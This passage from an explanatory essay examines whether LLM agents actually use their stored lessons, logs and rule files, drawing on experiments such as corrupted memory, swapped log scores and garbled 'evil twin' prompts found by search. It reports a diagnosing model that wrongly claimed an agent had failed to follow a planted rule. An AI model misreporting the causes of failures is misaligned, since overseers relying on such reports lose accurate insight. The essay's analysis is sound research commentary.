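Zhao and colleagues tested four existing designs. ExpeL learns before deployment by attempting training tasks, retrying failures up to three times, and extracting general lessons from its successes and failures. For each new task, it receives these lessons along with logs of successful attempts at similar tasks. G-Memory serves a team of agents, which share lessons, reference logs that the designers collected in advance, and logs from the agents' own work. Dynamic Cheatsheet's context combines a notebook with earlier answers, and ReasoningBank stores only lessons.

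The tests covered nine benchmarks of question answering, mathematics, household tasks and web use. The abstract gives the number of models as 13, which matches the list in the setup section, although that section states the total as 10. No design ran on all nine benchmarks. ReasoningBank, for example, ran only on WebArena's simulated websites.

Damaging the logs usually hurt performance a lot, while damaging the lessons had little effect. Some of the clearest figures come from G-Memory on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Converted from percentages into tasks, they are:

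| Model | Change | Tasks completed, out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 105 |
| Qwen3-235B | Agents' own logs emptied | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reference logs replaced with irrelevant ones | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with filler | 104 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 101 |
| GPT-5.2 | Agents' own logs shuffled | 63 |

Agents completed one fewer task when every lesson was replaced with meaningless characters. The loss of nine tasks when the agents' own logs were empty could be partly luck, but losses of about 40 are far too large to be explained by luck. These larger losses show that the agents follow their logs, but they don't measure how much good logs help, because a log from the wrong task can mislead an agent as well as deprive it of useful information.

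The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises a study of agent memory that also suggests agents copy from records. The more closely a task resembled a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output in that record. This is a correlation, and similar tasks often call for similar outputs anyway, so the experiments with damaged logs are better evidence.

The lessons may have mattered little only because the logs contained the same information. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, for example, an earlier answer can contain the same program as the notebook. ReasoningBank offers a test of this explanation because its agent has no logs to use instead. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant ones or filler, did hardly any harm, and some scores rose slightly.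 Most of the benefit therefore seemed not to depend on the lessons' content. Zhao and colleagues suspect that superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text, produce part of the gain.

That is a surprising conclusion to draw from modest samples. Each of the four groups contains between 106 and 187 tasks, so at a success rate near 50 per cent each score has a standard error (the typical error from testing a limited number of tasks) of 4 to 5 percentage points. If removing the lessons had no effect and each group's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still fall one time in 16. The lessons may therefore have helped less than they appear to, leaving little benefit for the filler to preserve.

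The appendices report similar results with three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ExpeL, Gemini 3 Pro in ReasoningBank and GPT-5.2 in G-Memory. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 on HotpotQA with its lessons intact and between 47 and 56 with damaged ones. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, the larger ones completed more tasks but were still much more sensitive to the logs than to the lessons. ExpeL's model writes its own lessons, and Zhao and colleagues reason that larger models should write better ones, so poor writing is unlikely to fully explain the weaker response to lessons.

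### Vague lessons

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations, beginning with the lessons themselves, which are often vague or don't fit the task. They collected WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types:

| Model and tasks | Drawn away from the user's goal | Relied on a wrong assumption | Concluded too early |
|---|---|---|---|
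| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shopping | 45.2% | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maps | 18.8% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shopping | 79.2% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, maps | 74.1% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The percentages could come from as few as 31 failures in the first row and 16 in the second, so small differences between rows mean little.

In one example, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons typed a query into the search box but never submitted it. It saw no chargers on the page, recalled a lesson about what to do when results are missing, and told the user there were none. The agent without lessons pressed Enter and found chargers priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

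In another case, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent had a lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. It cited this lesson, left the details closed, and reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label outcomes, and it labelled this run a failure. It labelled the run without lessons a success, because the agent opened an order and correctly added $350.42 for goods and $15.00 for shipping. But another example in the same appendix dates that order to May 2023, so the answer appears to concern an order from the wrong year, and at least this success label looks wrong.

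These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents ignore their lessons, since an agent that leaves a page closed because of a lesson is acting on it. Zhao and colleagues write that agents "disregard or misinterpret" condensed experience, and these failures are examples of misinterpretation. They help explain why removing a lesson sometimes improves the score, but not why filler works as well as the original.

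### How much each part of the context counts

The second explanation is that the model gives lessons little weight when it processes the context. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues used a technique based on gradients, which show how much the loss on the agent's output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. In the approximate version that their appendix describes, the score for a segment S of the context is:

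score(S) = (1/n) Σ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here n is the number of tokens in the segment, eᵢ is the vector of token i, and L is the loss. The double bars give the size of the gradient, so a high score means small changes to the segment's tokens would affect the output a lot.

The researchers ran this on Qwen3 models in ExpeL. Lessons scored low in every layer of the network, and logs scored moderately. The record of the current task scored highest in the later layers. Emptying the lessons section raised its score in the earlier layers, which may mean that the heading alone triggered some processing, but the effect faded in the later layers.

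Averaging over tokens can hide a word that matters. Suppose line 3 has ten tokens, "75" has a gradient of size 1.0, and each of the others has 0.1. The line's score is 0.19, lower than that of a log whose tokens all have 0.3, although the agent's decision may depend on that one number. Zhao and colleagues also measured the gradients only at the agent's final action. A lesson that guided the first step would already have affected the record of the current task, and the measurement would attribute the lesson's influence to that record.

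The timing of the notes may be part of the problem. Most of these agents receive their lessons at the start, long before a given lesson applies. *Decision Context* (2026), which examines how agents follow stored rules, points out that software can't evaluate some rules when the request arrives, because they depend on data the agent hasn't seen yet. The $75 rule is one of these if the amount appears only on the attached receipt. The paper recommends searching the rules again as the agent gathers information. A follow-up by Zhao's group, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), lets an agent consult its experience while reasoning, when a decision needs it. It reports that how agents use experience matters, as well as how they store it.

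### Tasks that need no notes

The third explanation is that a model may already know enough to do the task. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL on two benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly:

| Experience | Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-32B, Musique | Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-14B, Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
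| Unchanged | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Logs damaged | 63–65 | 43–47 | 55–60 | 41–42 |
| Lessons damaged | 63–65 | 44–47 | 56–60 | 34–44 |

With 100 questions per benchmark, the standard error of a score of 62 is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 7 points. Each version answered the same questions, which should reduce the uncertainty, but the table doesn't show how many individual answers changed. The figures rule out a drop as large as the one on ALFWorld, but not a drop of 5 points.

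They also don't show what the models can do unaided, because the table has no version with both the logs and the lessons removed. The agent got more than half of the Musique questions wrong even with its experience intact, so the benchmark wasn't too easy for notes to help. Zhao and colleagues count HotpotQA among the tasks where general knowledge makes experience unnecessary, but removing the logs hurt performance on it with both Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

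### When the success rate stays level

Zhao and colleagues define dependence as a change in behaviour, but most of their evidence is success rates, which can stay the same when behaviour changes. If damaged lessons make an agent fail 12 tasks it had completed and complete 12 it had failed, the success rate is the same although 24 outcomes have changed. Even if every outcome stays the same, the actions may differ. Without line 3, the expense agent might submit the hotel bill, receive the rejection, get a code and submit again. The claim would still go through, but the missing line would have caused a failed submission.

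Programming agents can follow written instructions without succeeding more often, so an experiment that records only success can miss the instructions' influence. Developers often give these agents a context file with instructions for working on a particular project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) examined four such agents and found that they generally followed the instructions, ran more tests and explored more of the code, but their success rates didn't change significantly. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared ways of supplying these files to Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs. The study also found no measurable effect on correctness, and it ruled out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed mostly because they implemented features badly, which more information about the project couldn't fix.

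*Delivered, Not Used* traces individual notes through the logs of software repairs. Its method, MemUse, compares each note with what the agent could already see, then looks for later actions that used something specific to the note. A language model makes these judgements and must cite the steps that support them. The notes had no apparent effect on success rates. The agent succeeded 72.95 per cent of the time without memory, and between 72.65 and 73.35 per cent of the time with three memory systems, one of them tested in two configurations.

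In the logs, agents acted on some of their notes, but very few. Of the notes that were relevant to the task, 51 to 80 per cent went unused, depending on the system. About half or more of these unused notes contained information that was new to the agent, so repetition only partly explains why they went unused. The agents acted on 714 notes. MemUse rated 421 of these uses as beneficial, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and couldn't determine the effect of the other 213.

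Of the 383 attempts with a beneficial use of a note and a known result, 89 still failed. Five of the 16 attempts with a harmful use succeeded. In one of these five, a stored procedure sent the agent to the wrong part of the program, but the agent recovered and completed the repair. More than half of the notes first influenced an action after the step in which the agent first received them, so checking only the next action would miss many effects.

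MemUse observes agents without intervening, so it can't establish what the agent would have done without a note. It probably undercounts the influence of vague lessons. If a note advises running the tests and the agent runs them, the judge counts the note as used only if some specific detail connects the two, because programmers run tests anyway. Still, the low rate of use supports Zhao and colleagues' general finding, and it comes from a newer model, GPT-6 Luna.

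### Swapping the scores in a log

*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests which part of a record an agent uses. It measures actions directly and keeps the content of the records. Suppose a log shows that method A scored 0.9 and method B scored 0.1. The researchers can swap the two scores, move the complete records to different places in the log, or rename both methods consistently in the log and in the list of available choices. An agent that compares average scores should switch to B after the swap but stick with A after the other two changes, while an agent that always picks the first record may change its choice after the move.

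The basic measure is action disagreement, the share of decisions that differ between two versions of the log. To allow for random variation, the researchers run each version twice and subtract the disagreement between repeats of the same version. If actions differ in 60 per cent of comparisons between the original and edited logs, and in 20 per cent of comparisons between identical logs, the edit accounts for 40 percentage points of the disagreement.

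In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra chose among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier, using a log of 24 earlier results. The researchers had designed the logs so that different decision rules would lead to different choices. After the correction, swapping scores changed 81 per cent of decisions, while moving complete records or renaming consistently changed none. With the full log, GPT-6 Astra always chose the method with the highest average score, both before and after the swap. This is strong evidence that the scores in the log causally affected its choices.

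The agent still relied on its notes when it could collect new evidence. In a planning experiment, Astra read a log of eight earlier results and ran three new trials before submitting a solution. Swapping the scores in the log changed 71 per cent of first trials and 88 per cent of final submissions. The average final score fell from 0.618 to 0.359. A search that had the same false log but picked its three trials at random scored 0.443.

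A third experiment gave Astra 24 programming bugs to fix, each with twelve candidate patches and a short log of earlier attempts. The swap changed the first action in 60 per cent of cases but the final patch in only 17 per cent, so checking only the final patches would have missed most of the changes in first actions. The score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

Xu and colleagues also show why switching the memory off completely isn't a sufficient test. They trained five pairs of small memory programs. The two programs in each pair made the same decisions as each other, both with the full history and with none. When the researchers moved intact records to new positions, one program in each pair made exactly the same decisions as before, while the other changed between 54 and 80 per cent of them. The second program had come to depend on the order of the records, which a comparison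 with and without memory couldn't reveal.

This evidence comes from logs of scores with a few fixed options, so it supports the finding that agents depend on raw experience but doesn't contradict the finding about lessons. A note's influence can also depend on what else is in the store. *Does memory credit travel?* (Alessio Rocchi, 2026), which Xu and colleagues mention, uses a method called CAMEO to compare an entry on its own with the same entry in a larger memory. In the expense agent, removing line 3 might change what the agent does if it is the only note, but not if the log of the train claim is there too. An operator who tested the line by itself would then overestimate the effect of deleting it from the full file.

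### Rules that agents do follow

Agents can depend strongly on condensed text when it gives them specific directions. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Skills, which are instruction files for programming agents. They compared old and new versions of real files to find rules that project maintainers had added, then wrote requests that needed one of these rules but didn't mention it. They counted how many answers contained the required command or file name.

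In one file, a new rule required the agent to read an index of projects before saving a note. None of 80 answers followed the rule with the old version of the file, but 43 of 80 did with the new one. Across 16 open-weight models, adding a rule raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points. An answer can pass this check just by repeating a name from the file, but when people judged a sample of the answers, the estimated gain was larger, about 52 points. When agents carried out the work in an isolated test environment, judges who didn't know which version an agent had used found that correctness rose by about 10 points.

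The gain came mainly from rules that named a command or path missing from the old file, so Wang and colleagues were testing information that a model could hardly guess, on requests chosen so that the rule applied. Zhao and colleagues' printed examples are much more general. One lesson recommends looking up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Replacing that lesson with filler therefore removes much less than replacing the name of a required file, which the model can't supply itself. The two studies are compatible, and line 3, which gives an exact amount and a required code, is closer to the rules that Wang and colleagues tested.

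*Decision Context* repeatedly found that agents complied more often with memory written as directives, a pattern it calls the "Only Rules Rule". Agents also need to read the rule, and in Wang and colleagues' study, agents that had to decide for themselves whether to open the file kept only about half of the gain in required actions.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) edited lessons that agents had drawn from their own experience, rather than rules written by maintainers. In *Is this machine playing?*, they put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, without a task. The agents could climb, stack blocks and throw things. The software cleared their context every hour, so the agents kept only what was in their files. The files described techniques in detail, such as a ten-step route up the highest point with coordinates for each step.

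Afterwards, the researchers gave the agents measurable goals, such as building a tall tower in a limited time. Erasing the entries on a technique made the agents worse at the task that needed it but had little effect on other tasks. Some beliefs the agents had formed on the island were wrong. One agent, for example, had recorded that it couldn't place a rock, then later tried again and found that it could. Erasing a false belief improved performance. The effects of these edits are direct evidence that the agents depended on what they had written. The unfamiliar island and precise entries were good conditions for finding such dependence.

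Agents can follow a rule even when it makes them fail. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), researchers planted rules in an agent's instructions, including one to write numbers as words. Following it, the agent answered "five" where the test required "5" and got no credit.

### What agents report about their notes

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and it often mentions their notes. In the refund example, the agent cited the lesson about order details just before it decided not to open them. This does not prove that the lesson caused the decision, because stated reasoning, like notes, may not reflect the process that produced the answer. It may instead justify an answer that the model would have given anyway. Reasoning can also leave out an influence, as in the Turpin study, where models followed a hint without mentioning it.

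In the experiment with planted rules, a model diagnosed the failures involving numbers. It mentioned the rule about number words in 7 of 12 cases, and in 6 of those 7 it claimed that the agent had failed to follow the rule. In fact, the agent's answers didn't match because it had followed the rule exactly. Someone who relied on these diagnoses would have concluded that the rule had too little influence and might have strengthened its wording.

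## Why a readable note may not mean to the model what it means to a reader

Altering a note can show that it affects an agent's behavior, but not that it does so through the meaning a person finds in it. Line 3 of the expense agent's notes reads, "Claims above $75 need an approval code." A person understands this as a rule that applies only above $75. The model turns the line into vectors and computes its next output from them and the rest of the context. Suppose the agent then asks for a code for a $140 hotel bill but not for a $20 taxi ride, as a reader would expect. The line may only have strengthened a link between hotels and approval codes, in which case the agent will also ask for a code for a $60 hotel bill, which the rule doesn't require.

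A sentence's effect on the model's computation may therefore not match what it tells a person, and since 2021 researchers have found many texts where the two differ. Most of these studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures can't be assumed to apply to current models, and later work has weakened some of the conclusions.

### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models two sentences and scored them on whether they could tell if the first implied the second. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the sentences, in five categories:

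| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that …?" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as …?" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Empty | The two sentences with nothing added |

Irrelevant templates worked as well as instructive ones for every model that learned from examples. Misleading templates gave mixed results, and empty ones usually did much worse. Most of these models learned through further training, which changed their weights. GPT-3 only read 16 examples in its context, so it is closer to a frozen agent. It did about equally well with every category of template except the empty one.

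T0++, a model trained on many written instructions, was given no examples. It scored 78 per cent when the template asked whether the first sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so if it had judged grammar, it would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7 per cent. But T0++ was the only model whose average score was significantly higher with instructive templates than with each of the other categories.

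Some words did affect the models' performance. When Webson and Pavlick trained a small model to answer "no" for "yes" and "yes" for "no", its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 percentage points lower than with the usual answers. The answer words mattered more than the instruction, which few people would guess from reading the prompt.

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with such prompts, and found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72 per cent when the only "instruction" was a complaint about inflections and Middle English. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, and people scored 79 per cent, though on easier sentences that the researchers had picked by hand. Without a usable instruction, both people and models guessed the intended task.

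Misleading instructions did separate people from most models. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the question asked and the question of whether the first sentence implies the second had opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence explained that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second was "A female rabbit is called a buck." The sentences share many words, but the first doesn't imply the second. When asked about shared words, people mostly answered that question, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to answer the one about implication. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. For one template asking whether two sentences had the same meaning, all its answers fitted the implication question instead.

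The finding that filler text can work as well as an agent's lessons doesn't show that the agent misreads its notes. The agent may be ignoring the filler, as a person would skip a page of meaningless characters in a handbook and do the job as usual. A wrong but relevant note, such as line 3 with a different threshold, is a better test of whether the agent responds to what a line says.

### Examples with the wrong answers

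Stored examples can mislead a reader in a similar way. Suppose the expense agent's file contains the entries "Hotel, $120: code needed" and "Taxi, $18: no code". A reader would assume the agent learns from them which claims need a code. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this assumption by replacing the answers in such examples with random ones. They used six language models, each with two ways of producing an answer, on up to 26 datasets. Each model normally read 16 examples before a new question.

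Random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In a follow-up with two of the models, examples with only wrong answers kept 92 to 100 per cent of the benefit of correct ones in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, GPT-J's performance on classification fell by nearly 10 per cent.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the answer directly. Apparently, the examples showed the models what kind of question they would get and which answers were possible, while the models supplied the connection between question and answer themselves.

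Newer models make more use of the answers. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) mentions a 2023 finding that larger models can override their prior expectations when examples contradict them. GPT-6 Astra changed most of its decisions when researchers swapped the scores in its log, and false critiques drove GPT-5's accuracy on medical statements to almost zero. So Min and colleagues' result doesn't describe current models, but the difference matters for any store that stays in use after the model it was written for is replaced. An expense agent with mislabelled examples in its file might work well for a year because its model makes little use of the labels, and then start failing, with the file unchanged, when the company upgrades to a model that follows them.

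### Effective nonsense

Some researchers let a program search for whatever text works best, even if it makes no sense. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to choose the words of a prompt, rewarding it according to how well another, frozen model then did the task. On seven classification tests, its five-token prompts averaged 75.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.6 per cent for prompts written by people. Many of the best prompts were gibberish. For example, "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" made a model rewrite sentences with a different sentiment.

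Deng and colleagues also restricted the search to fluent text. It then found prompts such as "I love my life (", which did worse, with the score for preserving a sentence's content falling from 72.1 to 52.4. This shows that a search for the best score may have to give up some performance to keep its prompts readable. But these prompts had only five tokens, so the result doesn't show that a page of clear instructions must do worse than a page of gibberish.

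Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that do the same job as a particular readable one. They took 100 ordinary prompts, had the model Vicuna write 100 responses to each, and looked for another prompt that would make those responses as likely as possible. They measured the distance between the original prompt p* and a candidate p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

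d(p*, p) = average of [log P(response | p*) − log P(response | p)]

The average is over responses the model writes to the original prompt. If a response has probability 0.02 given the original prompt and 0.01 given the candidate, it contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The distance is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same responses and guessed what the prompt had been.

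| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Distance of the guess | Distance of the garbled twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe the star formation process." | "What leads to the creation of new stars?" | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." | "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" | 14.0 | 4.3 |

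The search found a closer prompt for 92 of the 100 originals when it started from GPT-4's guess. The comparison is a little unfair to readable text, because the guesses often leave something out. The guess about soil omits the number two, and the one about AI omits the request for an opinion. But the gap also appeared when the guess was nearly a paraphrase. For a request to create a data model for a car-sharing driver, the guess's distance was 15.9 and the twin's was 1.6.

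The twins are partly readable. The one for the soil prompt, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", contains "aerate soil", "két" (Hungarian for "two") and a word that begins with "ways", so a patient reader could guess part of its meaning. The strange parts matter too, since replacing tokens at random harmed the twins more than it harmed ordinary prompts. Melamed and colleagues penalized text that wasn't fluent and, separately, restricted the search to common English tokens, but neither change brought the twins closer to the original prompts.

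### Vectors that spell out another task

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) found an even wider gap between wording and effect, though it studied learned vectors rather than written prompts. One way to read such a vector is to look up the word whose own vector matches it most closely. The researchers chose a text and trained vectors to spell it out when read this way, while making GPT-2 do a particular task. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 described other tasks and 30 were random sentences.

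On four of the five tasks, the words recovered from the vectors overlapped with the chosen text by an average of at least 94 per cent, and accuracy was at most 2 per cent lower, in relative terms, than with unrestricted vectors. On the fifth, the overlap was 86 per cent and accuracy was 2.3 per cent lower. The words recovered from vectors for judging whether a film review was positive could therefore be instructions for a different task.

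Khashabi and colleagues show that translating vectors into the nearest words can produce fluent text unrelated to what the vectors do. This matters for agents with latent memory, because a designer might offer such a translation as a way to audit the memory. The finding doesn't apply directly to written notes, since a model that receives a note gets exactly the words on the page.

### How fixed weights learn from text

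Anyone can read a note, but it has an effect only when the model's weights process it, and that processing is hard to interpret in a language model. In a very simple network, a person can follow the whole process by hand.

Suppose the context contains two examples, in which x = 1 goes with y = 2 and x = 2 goes with y = 4, and the model has to predict y for x = 3. An engineer could train a model with a single weight, y = wx, by gradient descent. Half the sum of the squared errors is:

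L(w) = ½[(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²]

With w = 0 at the start, the gradient is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. A learning rate of 0.2 gives the new weight:

w = 0 − 0.2·(−10) = 2

The prediction for x = 3 is 2·3 = 6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a network layer can get the same answer without changing any weight. Today's language models use attention layers, which compare the current token with the other tokens in the context and add up information from them, giving more weight to closer matches. In the simplified version, linear attention, the match is just a product. If the layer multiplies each example's x by the new x, uses the result to weight the example's y, and scales the sum by 0.2, the output is:

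0.2·[(1·3)·2 + (2·3)·4] = 0.2·(6 + 24) = 6

The two routes agree because they contain the same products in a different order. Training first adds up the products of x and y from the examples and then multiplies by the new x. Attention multiplies each example by the new x before adding. For a starting weight w₀ other than zero, each y in the sum becomes the error y − w₀x, and the layer adds the original prediction back at the end. (Von Oswald and colleagues divide the loss by the number of examples, so in their notation the learning rate here would be 0.4.)

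A person reading the examples would say the rule is to double x. The attention layer goes straight from the examples to the answer, without computing the number 2 as a rule or storing it anywhere. The factor 0.2 belongs to the layer's fixed weights, and a layer with 0.1 in its place would predict 3 from the same examples. So even here, what the model learns from a text depends on numbers that aren't in the text.

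Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on many random problems of this kind, and a single layer learned to do almost exactly what one step of gradient descent does. They suggest that language models learn from context in a similar way, but expect their findings to explain only a limited part of this complex process.

That caution is justified. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that such proofs assume simple linear problems and a special input format, and that practical models use a different form of attention. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared the two kinds of learning in real language models and found that they behave differently. One of its arguments concerns order. Swapping the two examples above leaves the sum unchanged, but a real model's answer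 can depend on which example comes first. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proved a broader link between adapting to a context and adjusting parameters, but it still assumes squared loss, a linear final step and fixed features.

*Context Collapse* (2026) also describes a rival account, in which the model uses the examples to infer which task it faces. That would fit Min and colleagues' results, since examples with random answers can still reveal the task. Neither account explains how a large model processes a sentence like line 3, which contains no input-output pairs.

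*Learning without training* (2025) treats learning from context as an implicit change of weights. The idea is easiest to see with one number. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight of 2. Without a note in the context, the input is 3 and the output is 6. The note causes earlier layers to pass on 4.5 instead, so the output becomes 9. A layer with a weight of 3 and no note would also have produced 9, so for this input the note has the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3. With vectors, if a is the input without the note, δ the shift that the note causes and W the layer's weight matrix, the matching change is:

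ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

The equivalent weight change is different for each input. If the input had been 1 and the note had shifted it to 2.5, the output would have been 5, which corresponds to an equivalent weight of 5 instead of 3. The note therefore doesn't act like a single lasting adjustment that an engineer could inspect. The algebra expresses a sentence's effect in terms of weights, but doesn't explain why the sentence had that effect.

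### Other models as readers

If a note works because of what it says, it should also help other models that understand the language. GEPA's prompts and Voyager's programs helped systems other than the ones that produced them. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* by giving notes developed for a strong model to weaker ones.

The method, MCE, uses two agents. One writes and revises a "skill", a folder of instructions and code that describes how to learn from experience. The other follows the skill, studies the results of attempts at training tasks, and writes whatever files might help. These may contain rules, examples, or code that selects material for each question. A new version replaces the old one only if it does better on separate validation tasks.

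MCE scored highest on all five tests, four run with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the fifth with the smaller Qwen3-8B. On FiNER, a test of labelling financial terms, it scored 75 per cent, compared with 71 for ACE and 58 for the model alone. Ye and colleagues report an average relative gain of 89 per cent over the model alone, but much of that comes from a chemistry test on which the score rose from 6 to 20 per cent.

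Ye and colleagues then gave the notes written for DeepSeek-V3.1 to three smaller models. Each cell shows the score without notes, with ACE's notes and with MCE's notes:

| Model | FiNER, % | Diagnosis from symptoms, % | Criminal charges in Chinese law, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 / 71 / 75 | 63.7 / 79.2 / 89.2 | 0.36 / 0.65 / 0.70 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 56 / 71 / 74 | 65.1 / 68.4 / 82.1 | 0.24 / 0.19 / 0.27 |
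| Qwen3-8B | 59 / 63 / 71 | 65.6 / 72.2 / 80.2 | 0.27 / 0.32 / 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 17 / 64 / 65 | 51.9 / 51.4 / 70.3 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.03 |

(F1 combines how many of the predicted charges are right with how many of the right ones the model finds, and 1 is perfect.)

MCE's notes helped in all nine transfers, and ACE's helped in six. Llama gained 18 points on FiNER, as much as DeepSeek itself, which is good evidence that the notes contained information both models could use. Gemma's gain of 48 points is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to distinguish financial terms, or it may mainly have learned which labels exist and how to write them. Min and colleagues' models gained a good deal from that kind of information about labels alone. Gemma's reported average gain of 173 per cent is even less informative, because it includes a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 on the legal test.

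The same legal notes had very uneven effects on different models. MCE's version raised DeepSeek's score by 0.34, Qwen's by 0.18 and Llama's by 0.03, and ACE's version made Llama worse. The test is in Chinese, which may favour Qwen, a Chinese model, over the much larger Llama. The notes are also long, and Ye and colleagues think that small models struggle with long notes. They also think that ACE's notes may be fitted too closely to the errors of the model that first used them. They are comparing ACE with their own method, but overfitting of this kind is plausible for any agent. A note such as "Don't forget to check the date" helps a model that tends to forget the date but only takes up space for one that doesn't.

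Testing a note on a second model therefore doesn't prove whether the note has ordinary meaning. It may fail because the second model is too weak to use it or doesn't need it, and nonsense can transfer too. Melamed and colleagues took the garbled twins they had found with Vicuna, tried them on 14 models and had GPT-4 rate the responses. On 13 of the models, more than half of the twins got a response with the top rating. The figures were 75 out of 100 for Gemini Pro and 62 for GPT-4. Claude 3 Haiku was the exception, at 36. Deng and colleagues also found that their gibberish worked on other models. Language models learn from similar collections of text and may share associations that people don't have.

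Prompts don't transfer between models in a consistent pattern. Deng and colleagues' prompts transferred well from small models to large ones and badly in the other direction. Melamed and colleagues found the reverse within one family of models. If a note also works on a second model, it isn't merely a quirk of the first, but finding out whether it means the same thing to people requires testing it with people.

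### Notes in ordinary prose

A defender of learning in text can reply that nobody builds an agent's memory by searching for strings of tokens. A model that reflects on a failed claim writes in the kind of prose it learned from people, and usually gives a reason. Melamed and colleagues show that many prompts have garbled equivalents, but they used a search to find them. There is no comparable reason to expect garbled text from a model asked to write a lesson.

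Progress in language models strengthens the reply. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) notes that interest in replacing handwritten prompts with machine-made ones has faded because models now respond well to ordinary language. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) compared models with people on short statements followed by a question. When people couldn't reread the statement, they scored lower than GPT-4, and OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes. Current agents also follow specific written rules that they could hardly have guessed.

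This covers a lot of what agents store. A current model that reads "Claims above $75 need an approval code" most likely uses it roughly as a person would, and the older studies give no reason to expect a hidden, unrelated meaning. But fluent prose doesn't guarantee that a model will read a note as a person would. Webson and Pavlick wrote their misleading instructions in plain English, and people understood them. The models did the wrong task because they interpreted it differently, which could happen with any note that conflicts with a strong habit.

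The reply is weaker for a system such as GEPA, which selects prose by its score and so can keep a sentence that helps by accident. But GEPA is unlikely to settle on gibberish, because choosing among a few dozen fluent drafts is a much weaker form of selection than searching over individual tokens. Text can also carry content that a human reader misses, so a note that looks ordinary may still contain something else.

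When the model is competent and the note is plainly written, the more likely problem is the ordinary ambiguity found in instructions between people. Suppose an employee submits one claim with three receipts for $40 each. An accountant reading line 3 would probably add them up to $120 and expect the agent to ask for a code. The agent may instead apply the limit to each receipt and submit the claim without a code. Both readings fit the claim that led to the rule, which had a single $120 receipt. To check whether the agent and its human readers understand the line the same way, someone would have to ask several people what they expect in cases like this one and compare their answers with what the agent does.

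## What an auditor can do with the stored text

After three months, the expense agent's file has grown from three lines to 300, and the company asks someone to audit it. The auditor can read the lines, compare the file with earlier versions, trace a line to its source, rerun a task with a line removed, correct a line, or restore an older file. Plain English helps with all of this, but each operation needs more than the current text, such as old versions, complete logs or a test copy of the accounting system.

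### Reading everything

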